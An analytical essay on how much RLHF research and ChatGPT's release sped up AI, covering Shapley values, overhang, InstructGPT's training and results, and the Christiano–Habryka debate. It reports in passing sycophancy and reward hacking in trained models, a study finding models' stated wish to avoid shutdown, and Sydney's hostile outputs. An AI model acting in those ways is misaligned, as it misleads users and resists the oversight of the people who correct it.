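Two common measures of a team's contribution to a joint advance are the counterfactual effect and the Shapley value. The counterfactual effect is the actual result minus the result without that team. The Shapley value is the average amount a team adds when the teams join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In symbols, team *i*'s value is the average of *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*), where *S* is the set of teams that joined before it and *v* is what a given set would have achieved. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that the Shapley value comes from economics, where it was originally meant to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who had created it together.

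If two teams, A and B, together brought an advance forward by 12 months, what would have happened without one team's work depends on what the other could have done alone.

| What each team could do alone | Counterfactual effect of A and B | Shapley value of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Either could produce the full 12 months | 0 and 0 | 6 and 6 |
| Neither could produce anything | 12 and 12 | 6 and 6 |
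| A could produce all 12 months, B only 4 | 8 and 0 | 10 and 2 |

If either team alone would have been enough, whichever joins first adds 12 months and the other adds nothing, so each team averages six. If both are necessary, the team that joins second adds all 12, and the average is again six. The last row is the January and September example again, with B eight months slower than A. A adds 12 months if it joins first and eight if it joins after B, so it averages ten.

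The counterfactual effect of a team's work is what would have changed if that team had stayed out. People need to know this when deciding whether to do a piece of work, or when judging how much it sped up the field. The Shapley value is a way to share credit or blame for what everyone did together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses it to divide a group's blame among its members, and cites earlier work that applied it to court cases in which several people's actions had contributed to the same damage.

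The counterfactual effects of each team's work need not add up to their combined effect. In the first row they add up to zero, so each team can truthfully say that its work made no difference, although the advance would have come a year later if neither had done the work. Every laboratory in a race could offer this defence. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The effect of safety research depends on which teams are in the set. If A and B are both safety teams, safety research as a whole brought the advance forward by 12 months, but if B is a product team that would have done the work anyway, safety research did not bring it forward at all.

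Shapley values always sum to the total value produced, but choosing actions by them can lead to bad decisions. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, raised this objection in a comment. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) quotes and answers it. Suppose one donor has already paid half the cost of a project worth 15 units of good. A second donor can pay the other half, or spend the same money on a separate project worth 10. The second donor's share would be 7.5 for completing the first project and 10 for the separate one, so a donor who maximises their own share picks the separate project, and the world gets 10 units instead of 15. Ord proposed treating people who have already committed as part of the environment, and using Shapley values only among those who are still deciding. Sempere replied that this rewards people for committing early to a pet project so that others feel obliged to complete it.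 This reply concerns how to act when other people can anticipate one's choices, and does not affect Ord's arithmetic.

Sempere, who favours Shapley values, lists further problems. The shares depend on how one counts the participants. If two necessary teams share 12 months, each gets six, but if one of them is counted as two necessary groups, each of the three groups gets four, so that team gets eight in total. A laboratory's share could therefore depend on how it is divided into teams. Someone who only tells a capable person about a project can get as much credit as a partner who does half the work. There is also no agreed rule for who counts as a participant, and in principle the list could include the researchers' parents.

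Shapley values also require more guesswork. The analyst needs a result for every possible set of participating teams, including the empty set, which means four results for two teams and 1,024 for ten. Only one of those results was actually observed. A counterfactual effect requires imagining only one alternative history, so it is usually the better choice for estimating how much a technique advanced AI, as long as the analyst also reports the teams' combined effect.

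### Compounding and overhang

In the January and September example, the second team's arrival eliminated the lead because nobody had built on the technique. If early sales had instead paid for more chips and researchers, and the field had moved 10 percent faster for those eight months, it would have gained an extra 0.8 months of progress by September, which the second team's arrival would not remove. If the field then kept moving 10 percent faster than it otherwise would have, the lead would grow by a further 1.2 months every year. Ord's *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* draws a similar distinction between "advancements", which bring later progress forward by a fixed amount, and "speed-ups", which make it run faster. Estimates of how ChatGPT affected the pace of AI depend largely on whether it was an advancement or a speed-up.

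How long a lead lasts depends on what limits progress. If progress depends only on what the field already has, such as its knowledge, models and income, then a field that reaches a given overall state eight months early will reach every later state eight months early. If progress also depends on things that arrive on a fixed schedule, such as chip factories and power stations already under construction, the field will lose part of its lead while it waits for them.

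The overhang argument, which Christiano applied to RLHF, relies on progress of the second kind, because it requires the other ingredients of AI to keep improving while one is missing. In the January example, the history without the work follows this pattern, with slower progress until September and then a jump of six levels. If the field makes that jump in January, it can't make it again in September, so its faster progress early in the year is offset by slower progress later. People who make this argument usually add that the path with the later jump is more dangerous, because safety researchers and the public get less time with each level of capability before the next one appears.

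For the acceleration to be entirely temporary, the other ingredients must improve just as fast without the technique as with it. Someone must also supply the missing technique before the milestone that matters, and developers must be able to use it fully at once. The early start must also leave nothing lasting behind, whether money, trained people or follow-up inventions. If any of these conditions fails, part of the acceleration is permanent.

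There is little historical evidence for strong catch-up growth. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event had stopped a technology while its main input kept improving. The closest match was the land speed record. It stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War, then rose very fast from 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines that had been developed for aircraft in the meantime. Even then it did not quite return to its old trend, and another pause followed. Optical cables did catch up after a pause, but that pause was caused by the technology itself, because the next design needed three changes to work together.

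AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. For example, strict guidelines replaced the temporary ban on some genetic engineering in 1974. Investors and skilled people move to other fields during a pause, and the skilled people are slow to return. The chips used for AI may also improve more slowly, because AI developers are among their main buyers.

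These reasons apply unevenly to a safety technique that nobody has invented yet. No government has banned it, so there is no law to repeal, and researchers in the rest of the field keep working. Those differences make a missing technique more likely than a pause to produce an overhang. Lower demand for chips makes an overhang less likely, because a technique that turns a model into a popular product also helps pay for the next generation of hardware. Without the product, less hardware would have been waiting when the technique finally arrived. The overhang argument is therefore most convincing for techniques that improve models without bringing in many new customers.

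## What RLHF did to the models

The dispute over overhang began with RLHF, and OpenAI published enough about its first large use of the method to allow a rough estimate of what it added. The estimate depends heavily on what the RLHF model is compared with. People much preferred it to a raw pre-trained model, but preferred it less strongly to a model with supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), and exam scores hardly changed with RLHF.

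### The problem it was meant to solve

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, so someone has to define the reward. This is easy for a game with a score but hard for a task such as giving good advice. If the designer rewards something measurable instead, the system may maximise the measurement without doing the task well. In 2017, Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others asked people to compare examples of behaviour in simulated robot tasks and Atari games, and trained the system on a reward inferred from the answers. Researchers later applied the method to language models, at first mainly for summarising text.

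A language model has a similar problem, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from doing what a user wants. OpenAI used human feedback because, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), safety problems are "complex and subjective" and simple automatic metrics don't fully capture them.

Christiano also had a longer-term reason. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He expected RLHF to fail eventually in more fundamental ways, and was interested in more elaborate methods that might fix those failures. These methods all involved learning from expensive feedback, so someone had to get the basic version working first. Ngo is sceptical of how this turned out, and argues in *What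 just happened?* that little distinguishes the RLHF papers from what a far-sighted researcher would have written if the only aim had been more capable models.

### How it works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The procedure has three steps:

1. Paid raters write good answers to prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts. This step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
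2. The model produces several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and raters rank them. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that raters prefer.
3. The model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

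Raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. For a prompt *x* with preferred answer *y*₁ and rejected answer *y*₂, the reward model's loss is

−ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)),

averaged over all the pairs. Here *r* is the score, and σ turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers *y*₁. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the loss by pushing preferred answers up and rejected ones down.

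In a test that divided raters into groups, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the preferences of raters whose rankings they had been trained on, and 69.6 percent of other raters' preferences. The raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so there was little room to do better.

In the last step, the quantity that PPO maximises is not the score alone but

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)).

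π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model now gives to answer *y*, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the supervised model gave to it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was, it loses 2.3*β* points. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation of the raters. Without it, the model could drift towards strange answers that score well but that no rater would like.

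### The InstructGPT experiment

OpenAI trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, using about 40 contractors as raters. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The results below compare the largest InstructGPT with other models of the same size.

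| Opponent (175 billion parameters) | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning on the raters' answers | 73% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% (± 4) |

Putting a few worked examples in the prompt closed much of the gap without any training, which makes it an important baseline.

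The best-known result is still that the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3. Ngo quotes OpenAI's sentence about this and adds in brackets that the larger model had been "trained with supervised fine-tuning", citing the paper's first figure. If so, RLHF made up for a hundredfold difference in size even against a model with supervised fine-tuning, which would be strong evidence against Christiano's view that supervised training would have done nearly as well.

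The bracket misdescribes the quoted sentence, which refers to GPT-3 without fine-tuning. In their text, Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the small model beat untuned GPT-3, with or without examples in the prompt. But their figure plots how often raters preferred each model to the supervised 175-billion-parameter model, so the small InstructGPT beat that model if its point lies above 50 percent. Davidson and colleagues, who took their data from this figure, concluded that adding RLHF to supervised fine-tuning helped more than making the model 130 times larger. That can only be true if the small model came out ahead. The figure, as Davidson and colleagues read it, therefore supports Ngo's claim, but the quotation does not. The 73 percent in the table is a safer basis for the argument, because it compares two models of the same size and Ouyang and colleagues state it outright.

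After RLHF, InstructGPT also scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (common sense) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, a loss of performance that comes with making a model safer. They reduced it by mixing pre-training into the last step, so that the model kept training on next-word prediction with its original data while PPO adjusted its answers. This raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and recovered part of the loss on the other tests, and raters liked the answers almost as much. A stronger drift penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

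### What the compute-equivalent gains mean

Davidson and colleagues multiplied two ratios to get their figure of more than 3,900 for following instructions. Compared with GPT-3 given a good prompt, supervised fine-tuning helped more than a 30-fold increase in size, and RLHF then helped more than a further 130-fold increase. They could treat the ratio of sizes as a ratio of compute because OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text.

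The product is an extrapolation. It assumes that a supervised model with 175 billion parameters would beat a prompted GPT-3 thirty times larger, and no GPT-3 of that size, more than 5 trillion parameters, existed. The direct comparison between the smallest InstructGPT and the largest GPT-3 supports a bound of about 130. Davidson and colleagues also call the measure overly optimistic because it relies on raters' preferences, which RLHF trains a model to satisfy.

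They give a gain equivalent to more than 130 times the compute on three standard benchmarks, again because the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3. Two of the benchmarks test summarising, a task that OpenAI's customers often set and its raters judged. The third, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The figure for TruthfulQA is misleading, because when people graded the answers, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, so its training hadn't given it the equivalent of 130 times the compute. It could still beat the largest GPT-3 if larger versions of GPT-3 were no more truthful, or if the automatic grading was too generous. Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that automatic grading had overstated their gains.

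Scores on many other benchmarks did not improve, which fits OpenAI's account that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but users struggled to bring out with prompts. This is plausible because the training used little compute compared with pre-training. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second), supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and RLHF with the pre-training mix took 60, or 1.6 percent of the pre-training compute.

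InstructGPT's behaviour outside its training data supports the same conclusion. More than 96 percent of that data was in English, yet the model could write a story in French about a time-travelling frog, whereas GPT-3 responded with more story prompts. InstructGPT also answered questions about computer code more reliably. GPT-3 gave an answer to one such question about half the time, so it was able to answer, but users couldn't count on it to do so.

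OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) provides a more direct test, comparing the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7 percent before and 74.0 percent after, so the compute-equivalent gain on this measure is close to 1. RLHF added almost nothing to the model's knowledge or short reasoning, which multiple-choice questions test reasonably well. These questions are weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a long instruction.

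### Would supervised fine-tuning have done as well?

Without RLHF, OpenAI would probably have released a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, so that is the right baseline for measuring RLHF's effect. One estimate comes from the InstructGPT experiment, in which raters preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one 73 percent of the time. But the supervised model had learned from only 13,000 prompts, and better examples might have narrowed the gap.

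The quality of examples matters more than their number. The FLAN and T0 models learned from about a million examples each and still did slightly worse than the model trained on the raters' 13,000. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which public collections favour because computers can grade them, made up about 18 percent. In Meta's LIMA experiment (2023), researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RLHF, and people rated its answers as good as or better than those of OpenAI's RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 in 65 percent of cases. The two had different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, but it does show that a small curated set can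 be enough to produce a competitive model.

Two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 generation allow a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested "real but modest" effects. Some regular users thought the big improvement had come earlier, between the base model and text-davinci-002. However, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may have differed in other ways, since OpenAI used the best data available each time. Text-davinci-002 also depended on human feedback, because it learned to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. The comparison is therefore informative about reinforcement learning, but not about human feedback as a whole.

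Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano in the comments. He argued that RLHF gives developers finer control, particularly over what a chatbot must not say, and that controlling this had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. His main example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which gave hostile and erratic answers in early 2023. Habryka thought Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and that the result was commercially unviable. Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, noting that it repeated itself a lot while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which were trained without RLHF, did not.

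Nobody in that exchange knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the example is weak evidence. But it points to a flaw in the other comparisons, which mostly measure typical answers to typical prompts. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot also worries about its worst answers to people who are trying to provoke it. One commenter guessed that RLHF helps modestly with giving good answers and more with avoiding bad ones. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives this some support. In English, raters preferred the RLHF model on 44 percent of ordinary requests and the supervised model on 30 percent, which the paper calls a slight improvement. It reports significant advantages on harmful prompts. If that pattern is general, average preference scores understate how much RLHF improved products, which matters for estimating its effect on investment.

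### Safer answers and new failures

InstructGPT was popular with raters, but its safety results were more mixed. The clearest gain was on tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text. InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time on these tasks, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, Ouyang and colleagues say in their introduction that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvement small, though significant.

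When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The supervised model was the least toxic, but raters liked its answers least in the toxicity test, perhaps because those answers were very short or broken. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias.

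These results reflect OpenAI's choice to have raters put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The resulting model did what people asked, even when the request was harmful, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could make misuse easier. To make a model refuse, a developer has to reward refusals, which OpenAI left for later versions. The original experiment therefore improved usefulness far more than safety. RLHF let developers train in whatever conduct they chose to reward, so its safety benefit depended on how they used it.

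The same dependence on raters produces sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, and reward hacking, in which it finds ways to score well without doing the task well. InstructGPT already had a mild version of both. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it said that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged because they had told raters to reward humility, and the reward model learned to reward hedging. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

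Some faults blamed on RLHF also appear in models trained without it. Commenters on Christiano's post discussed an Anthropic study that found sycophancy and a stated wish to avoid being shut down in models trained with RLHF, but one of them pointed out that it found much the same in large models with pre-training alone. Critics have also blamed RLHF for making models' outputs less varied, using examples from text-davinci-002, which had only had supervised fine-tuning. Before attributing a fault or a benefit to RLHF, one has to check that the supervised version doesn't have it.

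Christiano accepts that a model trained on ratings will tend to produce whatever people rate highly, even if it is bad for them. He sees this as the reason to go beyond RLHF, and he counts the chance to study the failure in today's models as part of RLHF's benefit. Less optimistic people worry that raters can catch an obviously silly answer but may miss a subtle error in work they don't understand, in which case the training rewards the error.

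### What it contributes now

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports a comparison, judged by GPT-4, in which DPO had a win rate of about 61 percent and PPO had 57 percent. DPO can therefore now replace the reinforcement learning in RLHF, at least for some tasks. But DPO appeared only in 2023, so OpenAI could not have used it when it built InstructGPT.

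Recent experiments also suggest that this kind of training still changes a model's behavior more reliably than its knowledge. *RLSR* (2025) tests a method similar to RLHF that takes its reward from supervised examples instead of human rankings. It applies the method, with two versions of the reward, to three models that had already had supervised fine-tuning on a public dataset. TruthfulQA scores rose in every case, by 0.6 to 3.3 points, and scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, rose by 1.2 to 5.0. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 1.7. Mathematics scores rose for one model and fell for the other two, and all three lost between 2 and 5 points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The models and the changes are small, but the results resemble InstructGPT's, including the alignment tax.

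Reinforcement learning has since produced much larger capability gains on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs that must pass tests. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training, with no supervised fine-tuning first, had raised one model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Much of the benefit seems to come from models learning to use longer chains of reasoning well.

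This method was built partly on the engineering behind RLHF. In both, a language model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, often with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The Allen Institute for AI, which named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024, described it as the RLHF objective with a checking program in place of the reward model. Laboratories that had spent years making RLHF work on large models already had much of the software and experience needed for the new method.

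The kind of reward used to train reasoning models is older than RLHF. A program that checks answers does the same job as the score in an Atari game, and RLHF was invented to train systems without that kind of reward. PPO was also a general algorithm before anyone used it on language models. To attribute the progress of reasoning models to RLHF, one would need to show that without RLHF, laboratories with long experience of training systems on game scores would have been much slower to try the same thing on mathematics.

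## RLHF, ChatGPT and the pace of AI investment

RLHF may have sped up AI more through investment than through engineering. ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI trained with RLHF and released on 30 November 2022, quickly became the most successful AI product up to then. Christiano and Habryka made the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result, in an argument in the comments on Christiano's 2023 post about RLHF. Their numbers are guesses, but they explained enough of their reasoning for others to check it.

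### Christiano's case

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He saw it as a step towards harder methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He argued that researchers who skip the basic version can't test their predictions about how it will fail, and will struggle to interest others in failures that nobody has seen. Building RLHF also taught researchers how to turn a proposal into a working system.

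He thought the harm was small because RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at the time. He argued that supervised fine-tuning worked nearly as well and that cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. RLHF would become more valuable later, but by then other people would be even more certain to develop it. He generally expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part of capability progress, since they are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He acknowledged that the details of a particular case could outweigh this general expectation.

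Christiano also disliked slowing AI down by keeping it unhelpful. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He applied his overhang argument to spending as well, and preferred that training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion.

In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the hundred people who most accelerated AI, but not one of the top ten. He estimated that it sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during 2017–2020 and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. Both cover only his own contribution, so they leave out the rest of the team's work and the release of ChatGPT, which came almost two years after he left.

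He also says the benefit came later than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most work building on RLHF went poorly with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He therefore saw some merit in the argument that safety researchers could have worked on other things while waiting for someone else to develop RLHF.

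### Habryka's case

Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. After UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

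Habryka did not accept that others would have done the same work anyway. By his account, a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to build its own RLHF system in that time was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The gap was actually more than two years, because GPT-3 appeared in 2020 (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). The longer gap partly supports his argument, since competitors had even more time to develop RLHF and didn't. But it also gave OpenAI more time to improve the underlying model, which it did with GPT-3.5, so RLHF was not the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

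Habryka also saw a tension in what people had told him about RLHF. They said it did no harm because others would develop it anyway, but also that their own work was valuable because it might not happen otherwise. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF, and that developing it early was useful because safety researchers could start on the next problem before the method was worth much commercially. His position is consistent, but it depends on how much the early start helped with the next problem, and his mistake about debate suggests it helped less than he expected.

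### From $10 billion to weeks

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. If Habryka gave similar credit to GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and everything else that mattered, he thought, the total would far exceed the investment there was to explain. Habryka answered with a calculation:

1. Total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, including what companies such as Google and Microsoft spend internally.
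2. Investment varies by about 50 percent between years, which is $100–250 billion.
3. About half of that variation depends on which products succeed, which is $50–125 billion.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion is 8 to 20 percent of this, which seemed a reasonable share for by far the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. Ten billion dollars is only 2 to 5 percent of $200–500 billion, and he readily accepted an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 2 to 5 percent for one year would bring AGI forward by 1 to 2.6 weeks, so his one-year estimate assumes diminishing returns.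 Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the money that ChatGPT attracted to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and so to count for three to five times as much. Applying only that multiplier to Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka went higher because he expected ChatGPT to increase total investment, not just redirect it, and because he saw a small chance that it had enormously changed the race between companies.

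Habryka and Christiano disagree much more about the effect of RLHF than about the effect of ChatGPT. Their ranges are both for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, Habryka's estimate for RLHF is at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, so his estimate for RLHF must be a small part of 1 to 4 weeks.

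| Assumption | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of a ChatGPT without RLHF | Very similar | At most half as large |
| Value of the extra money for reaching AGI | No special multiplier | Three to five times that of other AI investment |
| When investors would otherwise have noticed AI's progress | Probably when GPT-4 came out | Much less certain |
| Whether others would have developed RLHF | Sooner or later, definitely | No clear sign of it outside OpenAI's circle |
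| Effect on the race between companies | Some further acceleration | A small chance of a very large effect |

Christiano later withdrew part of his objection about giving out too much credit. The variances of independent causes add up to the variance of the total, but the sizes of their effects do not. Suppose that investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. A hundred independent causes with a standard deviation of $10 billion each would explain all of it, because 100 × 10² = 100². The hundred effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the standard deviation of the total, because some of them cancel out in any one year. ChatGPT could therefore have had a $10 billion effect while explaining only 1 percent of the variance. This makes Habryka's figure possible but is no reason to think it is right. It also means that his fourth step does not work as a check, since that step treats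 effects as shares of a fixed total.

### The interface and free access

Several commenters thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and the people who built it partly agreed. Leike told Heaven that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year, and John Schulman, who led the project, said that standard benchmarks showed little difference between ChatGPT and its predecessors. Liam Fedus, another developer, said that adding conversations to the training data had helped a lot.

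OpenAI had also released text-davinci-003, an RLHF-trained model, to developers a few days before ChatGPT. It was far less successful, so RLHF alone was not enough to explain ChatGPT's success. A free chat page was not enough by itself either, since Meta had released its BlenderBot 3 chatbot on a public website in August 2022 and no boom followed, though its underlying model was weaker than GPT-3.5.

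Some of ChatGPT's appeal came from the quality of its answers. One commenter, who had used text-davinci-002 to write dialogues and run small Turing tests, found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. The earlier results had been unimpressive, though the commenter admitted that poor prompting might explain them. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said that putting a chat interface on OpenAI's earlier RLHF model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, although that model was worse at facts and at knowing its own limits.

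Schulman also described how someone could have built ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. People could have edited the model's own answers, trained it on the edited versions and repeated the process. He thought this would have come "pretty close", with a fair amount of work. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to imitate answers it would not have produced itself. His account supports Christiano on reinforcement learning, but the substitute still needs people to correct the model repeatedly.

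If ChatGPT needed both its interface and its training to succeed, people can truthfully attribute most of its success to either one. But Christiano and Habryka disagree about what would have happened with the next best training method, and those attributions don't settle that question.

### Text-davinci-002 and Sydney

OpenAI's documentation supports Christiano's position. *OpenAI models overview* (2023) lists text-davinci-002, the supervised model, as having "similar capabilities to text-davinci-003". Many attentive users believed for months that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, and *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an earlier post that made this mistake. If experienced users couldn't tell which method OpenAI had used, the difference in ordinary use was probably not dramatic. However, Habryka was more interested in how a model behaves when people try to make it misbehave.

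Habryka's main example was Bing's chatbot, Sydney, which Microsoft released on 7 February 2023. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a forum post from that month, describes the chatbot's failures as "definitely worse" than the jailbreaks its author had seen from ChatGPT. Yet Sydney had the stronger underlying model. According to The Verge, Microsoft confirmed in March that Sydney ran on GPT-4. To Habryka, this looked like a natural experiment in which a stronger model without RLHF had failed while a weaker model with it was a hit.

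The comparison depends on whether Microsoft left out RLHF. Habryka took this from the writer Gwern Branwen, who had inferred it from Sydney's behaviour and Microsoft's short schedule. When a Microsoft engineering leader described the safety work at length, she mentioned fine-tuning and tests for harmful conversations but not reinforcement learning. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. But The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, without making clear whether it did so before the release or after the complaints. A column in Communications of the ACM suggested that Microsoft had tried to apply existing RLHF training to a newer model and it hadn't worked. If so, Sydney would be evidence of the limits of RLHF.

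Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways too. It could search the web, so it could read posts about its own strange behaviour and continue in the same style. It also lost track of who had said what in long conversations. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, which used the methods of the company's main reinforcement learning project, also produced "pretty unhinged outputs" at times. Some of Sydney's problems may therefore have come from GPT-4 itself, which was new and hard to control.

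Some further evidence supports Christiano's reply that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. According to a news article titled *Microsoft*, OpenAI shared the new model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and users in India complained in November that Sydney was rude. Microsoft therefore had months to improve Sydney and some warning that it should. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft used only more supervised training, Sydney would keep failing more catastrophically than ChatGPT. Microsoft never ran that test. It first limited conversation length, and within weeks a manager was describing versions of Bing with RLHF. The episode is good evidence that a poorly trained chatbot can embarrass a large company, but we can learn little from it about how well OpenAI could have done with careful supervised training.

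### Who else was working on it

Huyen (2023) points out that machines had been learning from human preferences for over a decade. To judge whether others would have produced RLHF for language models, one has to know who else was close to doing so and whether they had learned the method from the same people.

- 2008–2012: Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, trained a program to play Tetris using a person's feedback. Other academic groups then trained systems on people's choices between two examples of behaviour. This work owed nothing to OpenAI, which didn't exist yet, but the systems were small.
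- June 2017: OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published their experiments with simulated robots and Atari games.
- September 2019: OpenAI published its first RLHF results for language models. In the same month, a team led from the Technical University of Darmstadt published a system that learned to summarise news articles through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on people's ratings of 2,500 summaries. The two teams worked separately, but both could have read the 2017 paper.
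- September and October 2021: Google published FLAN, and an open research collaboration published T0. Both teams used supervised fine-tuning to make models follow instructions, and both came out before InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in January 2022.
- January 2022: Google described LaMDA, a chatbot that it had first announced in May 2021. Google fine-tuned it on conversations and used people's ratings to train it to filter and rank its own replies, without reinforcement learning. It followed an earlier Google chatbot, Meena, from 2020.
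- April 2022: Anthropic published an RLHF assistant. Former OpenAI employees had founded the company, so this was hardly an independent invention.
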